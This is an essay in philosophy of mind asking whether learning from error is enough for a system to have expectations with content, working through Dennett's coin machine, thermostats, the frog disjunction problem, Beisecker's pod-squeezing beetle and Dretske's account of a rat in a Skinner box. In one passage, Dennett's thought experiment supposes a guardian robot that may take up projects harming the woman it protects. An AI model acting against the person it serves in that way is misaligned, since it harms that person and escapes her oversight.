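# Is learning from error enough for a system to have expectations about the world?

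## What it takes to be wrong: a coin machine, a thermostat and a frog

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out that a belief can be about an iceberg, but the iceberg isn't about anything. Hopes, fears, sentences, maps and films also have this property. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Intentionality has no special connection with acting intentionally or being conscious. Philosophers have puzzled over how a belief can be about something that doesn't exist. A person can sit on a chair only if there is a chair, but she can believe in Poseidon even though there is no Poseidon, and her belief still differs from a child's belief in Santa Claus.

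The content of a belief, a sentence or a map is the condition that the world has to meet for it to be correct. Something misrepresents when it has a content that the world does not meet, which is narrower than going wrong. A stone cannot misrepresent anything because it has no content, and a toaster with a short circuit has gone wrong only by breaking down. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Getting it Wrong*, describe a case without any breakdown, in which a healthy hen sits on a golf ball and tries to hatch it. They count this as a mistake because such behaviour threatens the hen's prospects of reproducing. Whether the hen also misrepresents the ball as an egg depends on whether anything in the hen has a content such as "egg".

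Philosophers emphasize misrepresentation because it separates content from mere correlation. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire, but smoke from a stage machine is not a false report of fire. If a state in an animal's head were only correlated with flies in the same way, it would make no sense to call it false when something else triggered it. Anyone explaining content therefore has to say what standard a state fails to meet when it misrepresents.

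### The learning criterion

Some philosophers look for that standard in learning. In *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, Beisecker (1999) defends their claim for a simple imaginary creature. The claim concerns systems that go through four steps.

1. The system forms an expectation, an internal state that links a present situation, often together with an action, to an outcome. A cat, say, has come to expect that the door flap will swing open when it pushes.
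2. The expectation helps to steer behaviour. The cat pushes.
3. The outcome does not occur, because somebody has bolted the flap. This event is the violation of the expectation.
4. The system changes the expectation because of the violation, and the change lasts. The next evening the cat tries the window.

The learning criterion is the claim that a system has expectations with content if it forms expectations, acts on them and revises them only when they prove wrong. On this view, such a system is correct or mistaken by its own standards. The word "only" rules out changes that failure doesn't cause, as would happen if the cat's expectation weakened with every loud noise.

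The criterion claims only that learning from error is sufficient for having expectations, so a defender can allow that some creatures have contentful states without learning anything. The cuckoo chick that hatches and rolls the other eggs out of the nest may be one. Fred Dretske, who built a theory of belief on learning, took the stronger position that innate beliefs are impossible, which makes learning necessary as well. Refuting the criterion requires a system that goes through all four steps and still has no contentful expectation. A coin machine, a thermostat and an unteachable frog cannot refute it, since none of them learns. But people find it natural to speak of error in all three, so they help show what learning would have to add.

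Whether a system has content, which content it has, and whether that content is its own are three separate questions. An encyclopedia has content, and it is usually clear what that content is. But the content is not the encyclopedia's own, because the print is about Napoleon only because people know of him and want to tell one another about him. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, and most people would say that their thoughts have it. Dennett and Haugeland imagine putting the encyclopedia on a computer that answers typed questions, and then replacing it with a chess program that has the goal of beating its opponent and hiding its plans. Many people feel that both are still tools, with only derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland call this theme persuasive but "not really an argument".

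Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on function, which a thing gets from selection, learning or design. Functions suit a theory of error because a thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood. Papineau's example in *Teleosemantics* is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees at a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. On his account, a call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. A leopard call is therefore false when there is no leopard, even if every monkey in the troop runs into the trees. The learning criterion is more ambitious in one respect, because its defenders want a standard that the system sets for itself, regardless of its function.

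### The coin machine

Dennett and Haugeland describe the coin tester of an American soft-drink machine, which they call a two-bitser. A US quarter puts the device into an internal state, Q, and the device accepts the coin. Some slugs (fake coins) also put it into Q, and it rejects some good quarters. Everybody calls these errors. But a slug puts the device into Q by the same laws of physics as a quarter does, and nothing in its physical makeup makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters-or-slugs. On their account, only the shared intention of the people who design, own and use it does that.

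Then somebody ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa, once an error, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is now an error.

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose argument uses this example, also asks about the first balboa the machine accepts. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, Dennett thinks that first acceptance is already correct. If the machine arrived by accident, he thinks its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon find a use for it. A counter still showing 1,435,792 from ten years of American service makes no difference. This suggests that memory alone may not give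 a machine standards of its own.

More important for learning, the coin machine's error in accepting a slug is not system-detectable, meaning that the machine itself cannot register the error and use it. A slug causes the same internal events as a quarter, and the machine does not change when its owner later finds the slug in the box. A process of revision would therefore have nothing to work on.

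### The thermostat

A thermostat does register what engineers call an error, a gap between the temperature it reads and the one it is set to. Bennett's example in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* keeps a room close to 68 degrees by closing a switch whenever the temperature falls to 66 and opening it whenever the temperature rises to 70. Responding to this gap seems like a step towards the learning criterion.

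When a room gets too cold, a thermostat acts to warm the room but revises nothing in itself, so the cold room is not a false belief. A learner changes its expectation when the outcome doesn't match it. Suppose the boiler is broken. The temperature falls to 66, the switch closes and no heat comes. A system that expected warmth to follow the closing of the switch would now have an expectation to revise. The thermostat just keeps the switch closed, and next winter the switch will close at 66 again, whether or not anyone has repaired the boiler. Or suppose somebody leaves a lamp beside the sensor, so that it reads 70 in a freezing room. There is no error signal, because the thermostat can compare its setting only with its own reading.

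The thermostat corrects its output from moment to moment, but this is not error-correcting learning, which requires a lasting change in what a system expects. The thermostat probably doesn't even have an expectation, since it has no separate state that links the switch to the heat. A person also chose the standard it works to, 68 degrees, by setting the dial.

### The frog and the disjunction problem

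The frog has no owner and no dial. Philosophers interested in misrepresentation have made it their favourite animal, as Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, remarks. A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly and eats it, and it will do the same for a lead pellet if someone tosses the pellet past at the right speed and distance. In the story as philosophers use it the frog never improves, and goes on snapping at pellets for as long as they keep coming. (Real frogs may be more teachable. The argument needs only some creature that is not.)

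Both flies and pellets cause the state in the frog's visual system that triggers its tongue. Most people would like to say that the frog mistakes the pellet for a fly, which requires that state to mean "fly". The disjunction problem is to explain why it means "fly" rather than "fly or pellet", since on the second reading snapping at a pellet is not an error. Anything else that triggers the tongue can be added to the list in the same way, so the frog would never be wrong.

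Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that mostly catches flies but now and then catches a bit of bark blown by the wind. It might always think "fly", or it might think "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark. It might instead always think "fly or bark", or always "something small and dark". All four readings fit the animal's movements equally well, but it has false beliefs only on the first. Bennett agrees with Dennett that ascribing beliefs would be pointless if nobody could ever have grounds for ascribing a false one.

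An appeal to natural selection helps a little. The frog's ancestors flourished because snapping got them flies, and lead pellets did nothing for them. But if nearly everything small, dark and moving in their ponds was a fly, it is just as true that they flourished by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Dennett discusses a similar case, in which many animals, from fish to human beings, have circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg guessed that, before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, the only thing in nature that regularly looked like that was another animal facing the viewer. The circuit could be called a detector of symmetry, of being looked at, of predators, or of predators-or-mates-or-rivals. An engineer who wanted to protect a fish might well choose this fast, crude circuit as a predator detector and accept the false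 alarms. Dennett thinks nothing beyond considerations of that sort determines what the circuit detects.

Jerry Fodor, who wanted a theory of error that did not appeal to natural selection, pointed to a difference between frogs and people. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse can walk up to it, look again and correct herself. A frog cannot tell pellets from flies, however often it tries. Fodor's own theory relies on a related asymmetry. Cows can make a person think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would make her think it even if cows never did. It is hard to find such an asymmetry in an animal that can never tell flies from pellets, and so it is hard to say that its state means "fly" in particular.

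Fodor's contrast is much of the reason learning looks like a solution to the disjunction problem. If an animal snapped at pellets, got nothing from them and then let them pass, its behaviour would distinguish pellets from flies, and "fly or pellet" would no longer fit what it does. Still, it may be too much to require that everything that makes mistakes be able to recover from them. As Oderberg and colleagues note, many animals charge at their own reflection as if at a rival and can never unlearn it, and a person may have a blind spot that no training removes. They still call these mistakes, but they mean behaviour that threatens the animal's welfare. We can accept that such behaviour is a mistake without accepting that the frog falsely represents a pellet as a fly.

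### Dennett's challenge

Dennett argues that people are no exception, and that what a person means by "quarter" also depends on purposes. He supports this with a thought experiment about a robot. Suppose a woman wants to see the year 2401 and goes into hibernation until then. Her capsule needs protection for four hundred years, with nobody there to steer the machinery, so she builds a robot that finds its own energy, makes plans, learns from past errors and bargains with other robots of its kind. It may even take up projects that harm her. Anyone who holds that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot's plans and mistakes get their content from her purpose, however sophisticated the robot becomes.

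But in Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, organisms are survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's aboutness is derived, so is a human being's, and that human aboutness comes from natural selection. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. When two accounts of what an organ is for fit equally well, there are no designer's notes to decide between them. Dennett thinks there is then no fact about what the organ is for, or about what a state with that function means.

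Dennett claims that no standard of error is independent of design or selection, and hence that content is to some degree indeterminate. Bennett could see no warrant for the "hence", and his doubt is reasonable. A shopping list has derived content if anything does, yet "two pints of milk" is quite definite. The learning criterion depends on the claim about standards, and it is compatible with a fair amount of vagueness in content.

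Dennett describes his robot as learning from error, but he does not think this changes its standing. Natural selection also works by trial and error. He argues that if trial and error within a lifetime can give a state a definite function, then trial and error over many generations can too. Learning, he concludes, has no special power to free a system from its design. Beisecker sets out the remaining challenge, which is to explain how something can be correct or mistaken about the world by a standard that can be understood without appeal to the purposes for which it was designed or naturally selected. Beisecker's answer is a creature that revises its expectations when they are violated.

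Other philosophers think Dennett did not justify his conclusion. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Adams and Aizawa find four claims in his discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. It is hard to see how he could hold all four, since saying that humans have only the derived kind relies on the distinction. On their view, street signs and sentences get their content from thoughts, whose content is underived. If thoughts instead got their content from language, then language would have underived content, which would be just as much a problem for Dennett.

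Adams and Aizawa also argue that any innate representations a person has are not representations for her genes, because genes do not use them. This seems to expose the weakness in the analogy. An encyclopedia borrows its content from writers and readers who have thoughts about Napoleon. Genes have no thoughts, as Dennett himself insists, so representations produced by selection cannot borrow content from them. This blocks Dennett's inference from selection to derived content, but someone who holds that thoughts have content in their own right must still say what makes a thought false. If the answer mentions what some mechanism in the brain evolved to do, the standard still comes from selection, whatever we call the content.

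### When talk of beliefs and goals earns its place

Bennett, who describes himself as in Dennett's camp, thinks that one can find error without looking into an animal's history. People explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and wants for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. In the case of the flies and the bark, he judges the snap by the rest of the animal's behaviour. If the animal has other ways of getting flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it is after flies and that its snap at the windblown bark was a mistake. If it has no other dealings with flies or bark, perhaps one should not speak of beliefs here.

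Behind that last suggestion stands a test he calls the unity condition. Any single movement of an animal presumably has a chemical explanation that goes deeper than talk of beliefs and goals, so such talk needs a justification. Bennett finds it in patterns that the chemistry would miss. A system's intentionality is genuine, he proposes, only if some class of its inputs and outputs

- falls under a single account on which the system did, each time, what it thought would get it a certain goal G, and
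- does not fall under any one mechanistic generalization.

A mechanistic generalization, in Bennett's sense, links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output, allowing for a few adjustable parameters. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the test, because one such rule covers all of its feeding. Another animal responds to various sights, sounds and smells by running, climbing, digging or keeping still, and usually ends up with food. It passes because its inputs have in common only that each is evidence of food within reach, and its movements only that they tend to get it. Bennett admits that there are cases in between where the answer is neither a clear yes nor a clear no.

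Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its claim to beliefs as soon as somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that the test rules out a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett was content to rule the creature out if one kind of stimulus always sets off its one kind of movement, but it passes if it makes the same movement in response to many different sorts of clue.

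By this test, the thermostat's "belief" that closing the switch will warm the room adds nothing to the explanation, since the rule about 66 and 70 degrees covers the same facts. The coin machine is an even weaker candidate for belief, because a thermostat has at least the rudiments of goal-directed action, while Bennett cannot find a goal for the coin machine. It does nothing to obtain coins, and if its goal were to get rid of bottles, every coin or slug that worked would serve that goal equally well and none would be an error. He infers that the example cannot support the conclusion Dennett draws from it. A device this simple may have no errors of its own, but nothing follows from that about animals with complex behaviour. If a frog's snapping depended on one mechanism, that snapping would be no better evidence of belief than the thermostat's switching.

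Learning has a role in Bennett's account, but it is not necessary. If an animal's many ways of getting food were a coincidence, they would give no reason to predict that it will dig when only digging will get it food. Either natural selection for getting food or the animal's own ability to learn which movements bring food would make them more than a coincidence.

The claim that learning from error is sufficient is harder to square with his test. Imagine a thermostat that starts the boiler some time before seven each morning so that the room is warm by seven, and that lengthens or shortens this lead time whenever the room turns out too cold or too hot. It has a state that links an action to an outcome and governs when the boiler starts, and that state changes lastingly only when the outcome fails to occur. The thermostat therefore completes all four steps, yet one short rule with one adjustable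 number covers everything it does, so by the unity condition there is no reason to speak of what it expects. A defender of the learning criterion must either accept that this thermostat is mistaken, by its own standard, on a cold morning, or say what the four steps leave out.

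## A simple creature that revises its violated expectations

David Beisecker, a philosopher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, set out in his 1999 dissertation, *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, to describe a creature that can be wrong about the world by its own standard. He published a paper on animal minds the same year, *The Importance of Being Erroneous*, and returned to the question in *Dennett's Overlooked Originality* (2006). In the 2006 paper he praises Dennett's account of mental activity as tailor-made for machines. But he objects that Dennett was much too dismissive of original intentionality, which Beisecker thinks could fit into a philosophy of mind very like Dennett's own.

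Beisecker accepts that maps, calculators and maybe even frogs have derived intentionality. But he thinks that to represent the world mentally, a subject must be able to get things right or wrong "by its own lights", meaning by standards it acknowledges itself. Acknowledging a standard sounds like something only a person could do, so Beisecker needs an account of it simple enough to apply to a beetle. He looks for one in what a creature does after a failure.

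### The parts of an expectation

Beisecker's account begins with a creature's responsive dispositions, or what it would do in any given situation. In his creature, these depend partly on certain internal structures, which he calls expectations and which the creature modifies after they are violated. The mechanism that follows is a reconstruction from this outline, and it uses only parts that a mechanic could build.

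Each expectation is a stored link of the form "situation, act, outcome". The situation part is an internal state that a certain kind of situation switches on through the senses. The act part is a movement routine, and the outcome part is a state that a certain kind of outcome switches on.

1. The situation state comes on and makes the link active.
2. The creature is hungry, say, or too hot, and its need favours some outcomes over others. Among its active links it picks one whose outcome the need favours, and carries out the act.
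3. A comparing mechanism waits a few seconds for the outcome state to come on.
4. If the outcome state stays off, or a different one comes on, the creature changes the link and keeps the new version.

None of these steps is described in terms of belief, desire or meaning. The thermostat that adjusts its own starting time has only one link of this sort, so it never has to choose. Beisecker's creature has several, and what it does depends on which outcome it needs.

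### Five trials

Suppose a beetle lives among blue pods, red pods and flat stones. It starts with three links: "blue pod, squeeze, sweet liquid", "red pod, squeeze, bitter liquid" and "flat stone, dig, coolness".

| Trial | Situation | Act | Stored outcome | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue pod; the beetle is hungry | Squeezes the pod | Sweet liquid | Sweet liquid | Nothing |
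| 2 | Blue pod and flat stone; the beetle is too hot | Digs under the stone | Coolness | Coolness | Nothing |
| 3 | Blue pod in the dry season; the beetle is hungry | Squeezes the pod | Sweet liquid | No liquid | The link becomes "blue pod, squeeze, no liquid" |
| 4 | Blue pod; the beetle is hungry | Bites the stalk instead | None | Sweet liquid | The beetle gains the link "blue pod, bite stalk, sweet liquid" |
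| 5 | Red pod; the beetle falls on it | Squeezes it by clinging on | Bitter liquid | Sweet liquid | The link becomes "red pod, squeeze, sweet liquid" |

In the second trial, a link is active but doesn't affect what the beetle does, because an overheated beetle has no use for sweet liquid. If the blue pod had been dry that day, the beetle would have learned nothing about it. In the third trial, the beetle acts on a link, the outcome doesn't occur, and the link changes permanently. In the fifth, the beetle gets a meal even though it was mistaken about red pods, so being wrong is not the same as being worse off for this creature.

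Beisecker says such creatures engage in a kind of rational, goal-directed activity. Squeezing the dry pod failed, but it was the reasonable thing for a hungry beetle with that link to do, and we can see this without knowing what purpose beetles serve.

Engineers can build something like this. Kline's *Observation-based Expectation Generation and Response for Behavior-based Artificial Creatures* (1999) addresses how to get artificial creatures to form short-term expectations from what they observe and respond suitably when events violate them. Dennett could grant that such a creature works and still ask whose standard it fails to meet.

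### A standard that nobody chose

Suppose an engineer built the beetle to spread pollen. Squeezing a pod spreads pollen whether or not the pod is dry, so the third trial fully serves the engineer's purpose. The beetle still changes its link. The coin machine's standard changed when it got new users in Panama, but the beetle's standard doesn't change when it gets a new owner.

The mechanism compares what happens with a stored outcome, and the engineer's interest in pollen plays no part in that comparison. Dennett could object that the engineer also built the mechanism, so the standard is still indirectly the engineer's. But this objection confuses where the mechanism came from with what it compares.

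One way to test this is to remove both the engineer and natural selection. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) discusses Swampman, a double of a living person that materialises by chance. Many people feel that Swampman's thoughts would be about things, but the best teleosemantic theories seem to imply that they would not, because a being with no past has no functions. A beetle that came together by chance, with the same three links and the same comparing mechanism, would go through the five trials exactly as before, and the mismatch in the third trial would be just as real.

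Lalor still gives history some role. He holds that content depends on structures that persist for the kind of causal reason that gives them a function. A chance beetle might meet this condition quickly, since after the first squeeze its blue link survives partly because sweet liquid came. If Beisecker is right that standards can come from a creature's own dispositions, the beetle shouldn't have to wait even that long, because it is already disposed to revise.

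### Why Dretske and Bennett do not go far enough for Beisecker

In his dissertation, Beisecker names Dretske and Bennett as earlier philosophers who looked to educability, the capacity to learn. He complains that their accounts still ultimately appeal to the purposes for which selection shaped a creature. The arguments that follow are a reconstruction of his grounds for that complaint.

As Buckner explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022), Dretske starts from neural states that indicate features of an animal's surroundings, as smoke indicates fire. When a movement brings a reward, learning recruits one of these states to control that movement because of what the state indicates. Recruitment gives the state the function of indicating that feature. Dretske calls the state that sets off the current movement the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the past connection that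 explains why this state controls that movement.

On this theory, an animal misrepresents when the state occurs without the feature and so fails to perform its function. The standard therefore comes from a process of selection within the animal's lifetime. Dennett had already argued that such a process has no advantage over the slower one that shaped the species. The standard presumably depends on natural selection too, because what counts as a reward for an animal depends on what it evolved to need.

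Dretske's account doesn't give the neural state N a definite content. Buckner sets out a dilemma for it that depends on how closely N must correlate with the feature F during learning.

- If indication requires a perfect correlation, P(F|N) = 1, the state means whatever it never occurred without. But then the animal cannot misrepresent anything while it is still learning, only later and in some different environment. Real animals make mistakes throughout training, and human experts go on improving for decades.
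- If a weaker correlation is enough, P(F|N) < 1, there is room for mistakes during learning. But the same state in a bird may be correlated to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small, dark, moving specks. All of these go together with reward to some extent, and reward learning responds to nothing except such correlations.

It is less clear that Beisecker's complaint is fair to Bennett, who finds error in the pattern of an animal's present behaviour. Beisecker may be thinking that Bennett needs a goal to count a snap at bark as a mistake, and that Bennett explains the pattern by natural selection or learning. If the explanation is learning, something must still make a fly count as a success, and an evolved need is the obvious candidate. Bennett could answer that the history of selection or learning is only his reason for expecting the pattern to continue, and that the pattern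 itself determines what counts as a mistake. This seems a good answer, but it still ties every mistake to a goal. The beetle that falls on a red pod is mistaken even though it is pursuing no goal that the pod could frustrate.

### Two types of error

Beisecker holds that creatures with expectations can make two types of error, which correspond to two ways expectations can fail to pick out regularities in the environment. On one plausible reading, either the expectation is false, or it is true and the creature misapplies it.

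In the third trial, the beetle registers only that no sweet liquid came, which could have happened for two reasons. If every blue pod has dried up, squeezing blue pods no longer brings sweet liquid, and the link is false. If the blue pods are as full as ever and the beetle squeezed an empty husk that only looked blue in the evening light, the link is true, but the beetle applied it to the wrong thing. The beetle should change the outcome in a false link, but after a misapplication it should keep the link and become more selective about what switches on the situation state. The beetle in the table can only change outcomes, so a single misapplication would make it lose a true link.

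Beisecker may have meant a different pair of errors, the second being failure to expect something that would happen. For example, before its fall, the beetle had been walking past red pods that would have fed it. Such errors can last a lifetime, because an animal that avoids red pods never encounters evidence against its expectation. They would count as errors for Beisecker's creature only in the sense that the creature would revise the link if it ever acted on it.

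The first reconstruction also brings back the disjunction problem. The beetle misapplies its link only if the situation state means "blue pod". If the state means "thing that looks blue", the beetle applied the link correctly to the husk, and its only fault was relying on a link that holds usually but not always. The beetle's later behaviour may favour one reading. If it starts to look twice at pods in the evening, it is at least behaving as though looking blue were not enough.

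### Intentionality in grades

Beisecker distinguishes several kinds of intentional activity by how far a creature is "on" to its environment, and he does not claim that a beetle thinks as people do. He draws these distinctions by adding structure to the simple creature, and each addition makes it capable of subtler errors.

For example, if the beetle can change only the outcomes in its links, it can be wrong about what squeezing brings. If it can also adjust what switches on its situation state, it can be wrong about what is in front of it. If it stores links about other beetles, such as "rival, raise claws, rival retreats", it can be wrong about them, and they can be wrong about it. Beisecker's own list includes primitive ways in which members of a community become answerable to one another. He leaves inference and language unexplained, but thinks that philosophers who confine thought to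 creatures with language, as Davidson does, overlook the boundaries below that level. In *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002), he explains why he isn't persuaded by Davidson's argument against animal belief. He expects a map of these boundaries to help people who study animal cognition and AI researchers who want to set reasonable targets.

Bennett also makes intentionality a matter of degree, but his degrees measure how well the facts justify talk of beliefs and goals, while Beisecker's grades depend on what mistakes a creature can make. The two approaches can disagree about the thermostat that learns when to start the boiler. It fails Bennett's test, but Beisecker could give it the lowest grade of intentionality, with exactly one thing to be wrong about. The thermostat would then no longer be a counterexample to the learning criterion, but we would have to accept that an engineer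 could easily give a simple heating device original intentionality.

### Two readings of "only when wrong"

The learning criterion requires a system to revise its expectations only when they prove wrong. This could mean that the system revises a link only when its input fails to match the stored outcome, or only when the link is false of the world. These conditions usually occur together, because when no liquid comes out of a pod, the beetle tastes none.

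The beetle's outcome state can stay off when a pod releases sweet liquid and come on when it doesn't. On a cold morning, the beetle's mouthparts are numb. It squeezes a full blue pod and liquid runs out, but the outcome state stays off, so the beetle gives up a true link. In the dry season, a child dabs saccharin on an empty pod. When the beetle squeezes it, the outcome state comes on, so the beetle keeps a false link.

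If "wrong" means a mismatch with the input, the beetle meets the criterion, and we can check this without first deciding what its links mean. But the mismatch is between two states inside the beetle. If a scientist used a computer to send its nerves the same signals in all five trials, with no pods present, the beetle would make the same revisions, so the revisions alone do not show that it was ever wrong about pods.

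If "wrong" means false, the error does concern the world. But only something with content can be false, so to apply the criterion, a philosopher would already have to know what the beetle's links are about, which is what the criterion was meant to explain. Buckner, who also bases content on the correction of errors, has to answer a similar charge of circularity. Hardly any learner would meet the criterion either, because a numb mouth, blurred vision or bad luck often leads animals and people to give up true expectations.

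Beisecker wants his creature to be right or wrong "by its own lights", which suits the mismatch reading, and also to be beholden to the way things are, which suits the reading in terms of truth. He needs some way to get from one reading to the other.

### Forgetting and damage

Taken literally, the word "only" rules out every real animal, because links also fade with disuse and can be erased by a blow to the head. Beisecker could reply that these changes are not revisions, but he would then have to distinguish revision from other change. The usual way is to say that revision is the mechanism's function and damage is a malfunction. That would bring back purposes that come from selection or design.

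He can do better by looking at what the changes depend on. Suppose the beetle changes its blue link after 80 out of 100 squeezes that bring no liquid, and after 2 out of 100 that bring sweet liquid. Forgetting would account for 2 changes in each case. The other 78 depend on the absence of liquid, and an observer can learn this by watching the beetle, without knowing its origins.

A harder case is damage that accompanies failure. Suppose dry pods give off a poison that wipes out whatever link the beetle has just used. This looks like injury rather than revision, even though the link disappears when the stored outcome fails to occur, and in a sense because it fails to occur, since dryness causes both. Now suppose the beetle has the link "blue pod, squeeze, no liquid" and squeezes a dry blue pod. The outcome matches the stored one, but the poison still wipes out the link. In revision, what happens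 to the link depends on whether the stored and actual outcomes agree, so changing either one alone makes a difference. The poison wipes out the link whatever the stored outcome is.

Beisecker needs a test like this one, which doesn't refer to design. A problem might still arise if a beetle's comparing mechanism were wired backwards, so that it kept links that failed and dropped links that succeeded. A biologist would call the beetle broken, but if its own dispositions set the standard, perhaps it is following a strange standard perfectly. Beisecker can reply by appealing to the goal-directed activity in his account. When hungry, the beetle still squeezes blue pods because of a link that ends in sweet liquid, yet it would go on squeezing them precisely because they were dry. The way it keeps links therefore conflicts with the way it uses them, and because this conflict is within the beetle,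 we can describe it without mentioning the beetle's ancestors.

### Russell's theory of desire and Wittgenstein's punch

A dispute about desire raises a further difficulty. Bertrand Russell proposed a theory of desire in the third chapter of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), which Beisecker lists in the references of *Dennett's Overlooked Originality*. Russell was arguing against what he called "the ordinary unreflecting opinion", that a person who wants an apple has the thought of an apple in mind and takes an attitude of wanting towards it. Najjar reports in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"* that Anthony Kenny took this opinion to be Hume's, but David Pears took it to be an earlier view of Russell's own.

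Russell explained what an animal wants by what satisfies it. The animal feels some discomfort, becomes restless and keeps moving until something brings it to rest, and whatever does so is what it wanted. It doesn't need to have had that thing in mind beforehand, and Russell accepted that people can be mistaken about what they want.

Wittgenstein replied that if he wanted to eat an apple and somebody took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch all along. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, calls this objection seemingly overwhelming and thinks that Kenny later put it even more compellingly. Griffin also notes that, puzzlingly, Russell had used essentially the same argument against William James before becoming a neutral monist (someone who holds that mind and matter are made of the same neutral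 stuff).

Russell's definition makes an exception for restlessness that death or an accident cuts short, and a punch looks like an accident. But an apple that rolled off a cart into the animal's path might look like an accident too. The obvious difference is that the animal wanted the apple, but Russell could not use that difference without assuming what he was trying to explain.

A parallel theory of expectation would hold that a creature expects whatever would leave its expectation unrevised. If a falling twig hits the beetle just after it squeezes a dry pod, and the blow stops the comparing mechanism for a minute, the link survives unrevised. The theory would then imply that the beetle was expecting a twig.

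Beisecker's creature can escape this version of the objection because its link stores an outcome before anything happens. The twig would have protected any link the beetle had just used, whatever outcome it stored. Sweet liquid protects only links that store sweet liquid as the outcome, and it would overturn "red pod, squeeze, bitter liquid". So the test that distinguishes revision from poisoning also distinguishes fulfilment from a knock on the head. Russell could not use this test because his restless animal stores no outcome that events could match.

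But the saccharin passes the test, because it leads the beetle to keep and revise the same links that nectar would. Stimulating the right nerve with a wire would do the same. So what prevents revision need not be what the creature expected, even when the comparing mechanism works perfectly. If the beetle expects nectar, something must make its outcome state stand for nectar in particular. Correlation can't do this, because the state is correlated with every sweet taste, and neither can revision, which is the same for nectar and saccharin. Natural selection might, since nectar fed the beetle's ancestors and saccharin did not, but then the standard would no longer be independent of selection.

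Bennett's unity condition suggests a possible solution. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he adds that nobody can interpret an animal's response to a single occasion without studying its responses to whole classes of sensory circumstances. One could study classes of outcomes in the same way, and ask whether they share anything simpler than being food. An imaginary beetle could check a squeezed pod by taste, by the weight in its gut and by whether it is hungry again an hour later, and revise the link if any check fails. Saccharin would pass the first check and fail the other two. A scientist could still use wires to fake all three results, but in the beetle's ordinary surroundings, the things that pass all three checks have little in common except being food.

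Such a beetle has a much better claim to expect food, because it checks in varied ways as well as revising. None of the four steps of the learning criterion involves varied checks. The beetle of the five trials can check only by taste, so when it gives up its link after finding a blue pod dry, the revision doesn't settle whether it was wrong about nectar or only about a taste.

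## A rat that learns for reward: what does it expect?

Real animals also change their behaviour after disappointments, and experimenters can vary one condition at a time to find out what the animals have learned. Suppose a hungry rat is in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever and a food dispenser, and pressing the lever brings a pellet only while a lamp is on. After some training, the rat presses soon after the lamp comes on. It may expect a pellet, or it may expect nothing, and reward has only strengthened its tendency to press when the lamp is on.

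### How a lamp comes to control a paw

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain how Dretske's idea that learning recruits a brain state to control a movement applies directly to this rat.

1. From the start, some state in the rat's brain, C, occurs when the lamp is on. C indicates the lamp, but it has no influence on the rat's paws.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the lamp is on, and a pellet drops. The pellet depends on both the lamp and the press.
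3. Reward strengthens the connection between C and the pressing movement, M. Many other brain states could have gained control of M, but C is the one that goes with the lamp, and only when the lamp is on does pressing pay.
4. C now causes M because of what C indicates. Dretske holds that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the lamp, and so represents it.

Dretske counts a representation that steers behaviour in this way as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". If sunlight on the wall later puts the rat into state C, C has failed in its function and the rat falsely believes that the lamp is on.

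Lockery and Stich find something close to this process in *Aplysia*, a sea slug. A touch on its siphon, a fleshy spout, makes it withdraw its gill. When experimenters paired the activity of one siphon neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron began to produce a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. The learning only strengthened an existing connection, but that doesn't matter to Dretske as long as what a neuron indicates explains why its connection grew stronger and the unpaired neuron's did not.

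The theory relies on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Dretske (2004) applies this distinction well beyond animals in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In the rat, the lamp triggers a press through C. The structuring cause is C's past connection with the lamp, which explains why C leads to pressing rather than, say, grooming. A physiologist could trace every step from the eye to the paw without explaining why this rat presses and its untrained twin does not.

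The same distinction led Dretske to deny beliefs to machines that have not learned for themselves. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose garage door opens on warm days because he has wired it to a thermostat. He chose the thermostat's metal strip because it indicates the temperature, but that fact explains the wiring only through what he knew and wanted. In the rat's case, an experimenter connects the lamp to the feeder, but the rat's own learning connects C to M. Dretske's objection therefore concerns a machine's history, not its materials, and would not apply to a machine that formed its own connections through reward. He rejected innate beliefs on similar grounds, since an inborn connection exists because of what happened to the animal's ancestors, not because of anything its own states have indicated.

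None of these four steps involves expecting a pellet. C is about the lamp, and the pellet only strengthens a connection. The theory also doesn't require the rat to detect an error, since reward could strengthen the connection by the same amount each time, however predictable the pellet had become.

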